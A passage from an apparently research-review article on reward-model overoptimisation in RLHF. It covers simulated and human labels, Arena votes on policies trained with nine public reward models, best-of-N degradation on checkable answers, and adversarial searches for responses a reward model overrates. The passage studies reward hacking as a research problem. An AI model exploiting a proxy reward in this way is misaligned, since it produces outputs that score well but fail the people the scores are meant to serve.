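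The decline reappeared when the researchers used 13 simulated annotators and flipped 25% of the training labels. It was strongest with both changes, but also seemed to occur with flipped labels alone. This supports the idea that noisy labels weaken the reward model and so encourage overoptimisation. Human labels are also noisy, since individual labels differed from a majority vote 35% of the time, compared with 10% for the GPT-4 prompt.

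Realistic noise made the simulated labels less useful for training a policy that people would use. Human judges gave the PPO policy trained on the noisy labels a win-rate of 43%, about the same as its 44% before PPO. With the cleaner GPT-4 labels, PPO reached 50%, and with human labels it reached 55%.

Dubois and colleagues used fairly simple single-turn instructions, one base model and a small group of crowdworkers. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer replies, and best-of-16 sampling raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters. Human judges gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO policy a higher win-rate than ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to keep its replies short. If users don't actually want longer replies, then the labels misrepresent what users want, and comparing simulated labels with human ones can't detect the problem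 because both favor length.

### Human votes on nine reward models

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025) provides the most direct test of how well reward-model scores predict human judgements of the trained policy. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, applies 12 measures across 12 domains, using about 16,000 human preferences and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers.

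To compare the measures with results from actual training, the researchers took nine public reward models and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each:

1. The language model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. The reward model chose the best response and ranked the others.
3. DPO trained the language model to prefer the best response to another one picked at random from the ranking.
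4. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compared the resulting models without knowing which was which.

The visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days. The next table gives each trained model's Arena score, which comes from a Bradley-Terry fit to the votes. It also gives the reward model's accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score | 95% interval |
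|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 64% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 61% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| *No preference training in the experiment* | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 61% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
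| Nemotron-340B | 61% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

On the usual Elo scale, the best trained model would beat the untrained one in about 55% of comparisons. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The largest, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 did better than the 20-billion-parameter one. In the synthetic experiments, larger proxies did better, all else equal, but public reward models also differ in their data and training.

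These votes are also relevant to the choice of gold models. ArmoRM, the gold model in several of the experiments on reward variance and reward errors, produced a gain of only 11 points here, with overlapping intervals. Skywork-Llama-8B produced no gain, and a later version of it is the Llama-based gold model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rise in the gold score is clearly not the same as a rise in human approval, though neither result proves that these models judge badly, because DPO may not have made good use of their scores.

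Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the Arena scores better than any other measure, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures based on how well a reward model ranked whole language models had correlations close to zero, and the correlation for RewardBench was negative. Emphasising each reward model's weakest domains raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because training can exploit a weakness in any domain. Their explanation fits the synthetic mechanism in which a high average hides a damaging error, but the increase is far too small to confirm it.

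With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and even that interval is optimistic because 0.77 was the highest of many correlations. In the table's published scores, removing one model, Athene-RM-70B, lowers the correlation between accuracy on checkable answers and Arena score from 0.60 to 0.33. The 0.77 is closer to the correlations Wen and colleagues found with flipped labels than to the near-zero correlations Shang and colleagues found with public reward models, but it is too imprecise to distinguish between them.

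Frick and colleagues also warn that their results cover only one base model, trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses. PPO generates new responses during training, so it may be more prone to overoptimisation and may need a reward model with different qualities.

### Synthetic findings tested with checkable answers and human ratings

The prompts with checkable answers can test for overoptimisation without a gold model or a labeller. Frick and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of up to 32 responses. On programming problems, many reward models picked worse answers as the number of responses grew. When InternLM2-7B chose among responses from Claude 3 Haiku across five benchmarks, its picks were correct 56.5% of the time at the best sample size for each benchmark, but only 46.2% of the time with all 32 responses. Choosing the best sample size after seeing the results exaggerates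 the drop somewhat, but the basic pattern does not depend on a gold model's errors.

Such a decline is harder to measure with human judges during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* says that human evaluation is expensive and too slow to provide a running score, and that nearly all earlier work on overoptimisation therefore used synthetic settings. The study instead trained policies on a reward model fitted to an existing preference dataset, compared saved checkpoints with one another, and converted the win rates into Elo scores. This gives a curve over the course of training without a gold model, but its reliability depends on who or what judges the comparisons.

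Experimenters can make forecasts once they have some human ratings from the setting they are studying. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) predicts how much human ratings will improve under a small amount of optimisation. One test used two proxies, a reward model and a language-model judge, on 1,600 summaries that already had human ratings. For each aspect of quality, the researchers calibrated the prediction on 480 summaries and checked it on the other 1,120, repeating this 50 times. Adding a second-order term to the prediction reduced its average error by 27.1% for the reward model and 24.5% for the judge.

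The more complex prediction was better in only 66.0% and 60.5% of individual splits, and the study doesn't claim that the result holds for proxies in general. The test also used a fixed set of summaries. A trained policy can write new ones unlike any in the set, and the sharpest declines in the synthetic experiments came from outputs of that kind.

### Separating the two errors

All these human results combine errors in the reward with errors in the optimiser. Nemotron-340B may have come last because it scores replies badly, because the pairs built from its scores were uninformative, or because DPO learned too little from them. A run on the hidden reward r* would help separate these explanations, but it is possible only in a synthetic experiment, not with real people.

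*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which searches for responses that a reward model overrates, shows how much detail is lost outside a synthetic setting. With a simulated gold reward, an attack succeeds only if the response scores above average on the reward model and nearly two standard deviations below average on the gold reward. With human or language-model judges, the study checks only whether the reward model and the judge prefer different responses. Its synthetic tests had shown that pairs of similar responses could meet this looser condition by chance.

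So synthetic experiments are still useful even though simulated labels differ from human ones, because only there can an experimenter measure the two errors exactly. Researchers can then look for the mechanisms they find in a human study, which need not be large. Dubois and colleagues paid $242 for human judgements of one model on 805 instructions. At that price, a developer who suspects overoptimisation could have people judge one policy at each of five optimisation strengths for about $1,200. Each win-rate would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large fall but not to locate the peak.
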